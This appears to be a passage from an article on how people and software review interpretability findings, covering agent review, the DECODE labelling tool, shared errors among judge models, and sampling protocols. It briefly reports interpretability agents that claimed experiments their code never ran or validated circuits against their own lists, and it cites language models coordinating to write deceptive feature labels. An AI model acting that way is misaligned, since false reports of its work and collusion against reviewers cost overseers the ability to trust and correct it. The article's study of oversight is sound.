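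The effects are large, and switching off random heads did little. But the second result would also follow if the three heads simply recall facts, because a model without them would tend to repeat whatever answer the prompt contains. The agent ran a proper intervention but, as with the "Texas" features, the effect fits several names for the heads. Wang and colleagues themselves recommend that people set the goals and the criteria for success, to help keep the findings reliable.

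### Who checks the agent?

By late 2025, agents could already run interpretability experiments on request. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) argued that the bottleneck had moved to reviewing the agents' work and deciding whether to trust it. Some agents claimed to have removed parts of a model and measured the effect, but their code did neither. One agent "validated" a circuit only by checking whether a part was on a list that the agent itself had supplied.

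Tan and his colleagues are building another agent to do the reviewing. It checks whether the code carries out the plan, whether the results repeat, and whether the findings hold in new situations. The first two checks are fairly mechanical, but the third is harder because human reviewers also disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise. Tan acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the reviewing agent.

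Looking inside a model may not always help an agent. Barez and colleagues report that current tools for doing so, such as activation oracles, have brought agents no clear gains, and that agents can also investigate a model through its behaviour alone. An agent's correct conclusion about a model is therefore evidence that it read the internals correctly only if it does worse without access to them.

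This matters more as researchers move from well-studied circuits to practical investigations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to decompose whole models to safety work such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Such investigations have no published answer to compare with, so a reviewer can judge the agent's conclusion only by the experiments the agent ran.

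## What should people still inspect, and how?

People can't read every label, graph and agent report, and which ones they should read depends on what they are trying to do. They need a random sample to estimate how often labels are wrong, but they have to search if they want to find a dangerous feature. If they want to correct as many labels as possible, they can let software suggest the cases where a human verdict would help most.

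### Letting software suggest the next case

Kim and colleagues built DECODE to suggest such cases, and tested it on an SAE with 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the user sees 20 text examples, five from each quarter of the activations ranked by strength. The user also sees three labels, written by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, each with a detection, a fuzzing and an embedding score.

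The software measures how far the three labels agree by splitting them into phrases and grouping phrases with similar meanings. Each label has a total weight of 1, shared among its phrases, and each group contributes

(number of explainers in the group − 1) / 2 × total weight of the group's phrases

The agreement score is the sum of these contributions divided by 3. Suppose each explainer writes one phrase for the invented feature 4112. If all three write something like "cancelled events", the score is 1. If one writes "bad weather" instead, the score is 1/3.

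The user then works through three questions:

1. Does the feature cover a whole concept? The user compares pairs of features with similar directions. One expert found a feature for words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not for "state", which had its own feature. The labels were accurate, so the flaw was visible only when the expert read both features side by side.
2. Do the labels fit the examples?
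3. If not, why not? The labels may have missed a pattern in spelling or word form, or a pattern in topic or tone. If the examples have nothing in common, the feature itself is at fault and a better label won't help.

At each stage, a small classifier learns from the user's verdicts and applies them to the remaining features. It also determines which cases the user sees next, starting with typical cases, then those it is unsure about, and finally those where it is confident but two other classifiers disagree with it. Disagreement among the explainers is one of the classifier's inputs but does not select cases directly.

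For the second and third questions, the classifier uses only 11 numbers per feature, which summarise the scores, the agreement and the activations. Its input doesn't include the examples or the labels, so it will tend to give two features with similar numbers the same verdict, even if one label is right and the other wrong.

### What three experts found

Three interpretability researchers used DECODE for about two hours each and gave final verdicts by hand on 88, 85 and 106 features. These are the totals after the classifier had labelled the rest:

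| Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels fit | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Examples have no common pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Labels missed spelling or word form | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Labels missed topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Concept split arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

All three experts attributed most failures to the SAE rather than the explainers, but the totals are less certain than they look. Expert 2's 1,187 features with missed spelling or word form come from only six manual verdicts. The similar totals in the first row may partly reflect a default setting that marks features with low average scores as badly labelled before anyone reads them. Kim and colleagues chose the threshold to divide the features roughly in half, although the experts could change it.

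To measure accuracy, Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the researchers separately labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had judged by hand. The researcher then read the model's reasons and decided on a final answer. The results below use F1 averaged over the five verdicts, where 1 is perfect:

| Source of the verdicts | F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, by hand and by classifier | 0.37–0.41 |
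| One expert, by hand only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert's classifier only | 0.23–0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

At least one expert had judged each of the 233 features by hand, and the combined result in the last row used those verdicts wherever they existed. The 0.62 therefore doesn't measure how reliable the classifiers' combined verdicts are on the other 16,151 features. The classifiers may do better on those, because the software deliberately gave the experts many ambiguous cases. One expert suggested showing users a random sample of the automatic verdicts, which would be a simple way to check.

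The study gives better evidence that people notice failures the scores miss. The scores alone identified only 10% of the features whose examples had no common pattern, and classified 58% of them as well labelled. In their sessions, the experts identified 67% to 87% of them. Still, the reference answers come from one person's reading, and the study covers only three experts and one SAE.

One expert read the phrases that the explainers agreed on before reading the examples, and later reversed three verdicts. The other two formed their own views first and had no such reversals. This is thin evidence, but hiding the labels until the reader has written their own takes almost no effort.

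### When models agree because they make the same mistake

Agreement among DECODE's explainers means less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such shared errors in models that judge which of two answers is better. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much information as

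n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In a set of ten judges built from five open-weight models, ρ was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. Three stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

Nobody has measured this correlation for DECODE's three explainers. If it lies between 0.21 and 0.56, they are equivalent to between 1.4 and 2.1 independent explainers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that shared errors produce no contradictions when they are internally consistent, so searching for contradictions between models would not solve the problem.

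Detection and fuzzing scores are a better safeguard than a judge's own opinion because they compare a model's predictions with recorded activations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges mark wrong answers as correct when they make the same mistake themselves. People should therefore also inspect some features on which all the models agree, because they won't find these shared mistakes by looking only at disputed cases.

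### What a filter throws away

A model can also select what people read. In the Wikipedia experiment in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, GPT-5.4 rated 1,000 graphs on five criteria, including hidden intermediate steps, competing answers and unexpected mechanisms. The researchers used the ratings to narrow the set to ten graphs and found two of them interesting. One was the graph with river features. In the other, the text stopped after "Academy Award for Best", and separate groups of features for animation, documentaries and other categories were active at once.

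This is an efficient way to find examples, but it can't show how often the filter discards something important. Reading a random 50 of the 990 discarded graphs would help only a little. If none of the 50 were interesting, as many as about 6% of the discarded graphs, or nearly 60, could still be. If researchers read 300 and found none, that limit would drop to about 1%. They could also mix in graphs with known mechanisms, such as the Dallas one, and count how many the filter keeps, but this would test only the kinds of mechanism they already know.

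The researchers also filtered the prompts, keeping only texts where the model's top prediction was the actual next word. The 1,000 graphs therefore include none of the model's mistakes, which may be what a safety researcher most wants to see.

Filtering features by label score carries a similar risk of discarding interpretable ones. Tian and colleagues show eight randomly chosen features that had low label scores but responded reliably to new text resembling their examples. Most of the eight seemed interpretable on reading.

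### A protocol for looking

Suppose that researchers want to know what share of an SAE's features people can interpret. The following steps would make their verdicts usable as evidence:

1. Write down the question and the criteria for a pass before looking at the sample. Otherwise it is easy to adjust the standard to suit the results. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which compares features across retrained SAEs, developed its tests on one setting and fixed its main comparisons in advance.

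2. Draw the features at random and report any exclusions, such as features that are never active. Selected features can't stand for the rest. In the ratings of Pythia-70M, which come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), features chosen for their role in a task scored higher than random ones.

3. Hide where each feature comes from, so that raters can't favour their own method. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this, except that a technical problem revealed which features of one model came from attention layers.

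4. Show examples from the whole range of activations, and state what share of activations each group of examples represents. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the typical text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Dividing the activations into quarters by rank, as DECODE does, can hide the opposite end. Only 40 of feature 4112's 2,000 activations are above 8, so five random examples from the top quarter would include none of them about two times in three. It is better to sample from bands of activation strength, such as 0 to 2 and above 8.

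5. Mix in control items, such as features from an SAE with random weights, without telling the raters which they are. If raters accept 80% of the real features and 60% of the controls, the 80% is weak evidence that the SAE has learned anything. Automatic scores need the same comparison. In *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), labels for an SAE with random weights had simulation scores clearly above zero on average.

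6. Have two people judge the same features without seeing each other's answers or any automatic scores, as Liu and colleagues did, and report both raw agreement and Cohen's kappa. Beyond two raters, more features are usually worth more than more raters. In a human study in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), the spread between features was about eight times the spread between participants. That was a different task, however, and DECODE's experts did differ in how strict they were.

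7. Test the labels on new text, including near misses such as "the two errors cancelled out" for feature 4112. Tian and colleagues found eight features with label scores above 0.9 that responded to none of the new passages written to resemble their examples. For three of these, the passages may have been at fault because they began immediately with the relevant words. Someone should therefore read the failures before rejecting a label.

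### How many features are enough?

If raters judge 24 of 30 random features interpretable, the sample share p is 0.8. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, estimates the range for the whole SAE:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 30 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, this gives 0.766 ± 0.139, or about 63% to 90%. The exact method that Kissane and colleagues used gives a slightly wider interval.

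Suppose two SAEs score about 75% and 85% on samples of 30. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −10 to +30 percentage points, so either SAE could be the better one. Samples this small can reveal only large differences. The intervals for Kissane and colleagues' lowest-scoring layer, at 60%, and highest-scoring layer, at 97%, do not overlap, but nobody could reliably rank their layers at 77% and 80%.

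To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 75% and 85%, researchers would need about 250 features from each SAE, or 1,000 verdicts with two raters. DECODE's experts took 45 to 56 seconds per feature to decide whether its labels fitted. At that pace, the two raters would need 12 to 16 hours in total, which is reasonable for an important comparison. Comparing the two SAEs within each rater's answers and within each layer reduces noise, but small differences remain hard to detect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did this with 342 features and still found no clear winner.

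### Searching for rare features

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare but dangerous features. Suppose that 20 of an SAE's 16,384 features are active when the model plans to deceive a user. A random sample of 100 features has about a 12% chance of including any of them. Raising the chance to 95% would take a sample of about 2,300.

Researchers can run a targeted search by checking feature labels for words such as "deception", or by recording which features are active when the model behaves deceptively. The first method misses features with wrong labels, and the second misses features that the chosen prompts do not activate, so it makes sense to use both.

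Kissane and colleagues' search for more features like their "board" feature shows how to check such a method. They knew which attention head produced that feature, so they selected the 586 features that depended mostly on the same head. They then tested automatically whether each feature was active where a repeated word should lead the model to predict the word that had followed it earlier. Of the 586 features, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 control features that depended little on that head.

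The controls show that few unrelated features pass the test. But the search did not cover features that depended moderately on the head, so it may have missed some. Similarly, a search for deception could show that a dangerous feature exists, but finding nothing would not rule one out.

People should read the examples for each candidate that a search finds instead of relying on the labels. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which language models coordinated to write deceptive labels, and a model that writes or scores labels for dangerous features might do the same.
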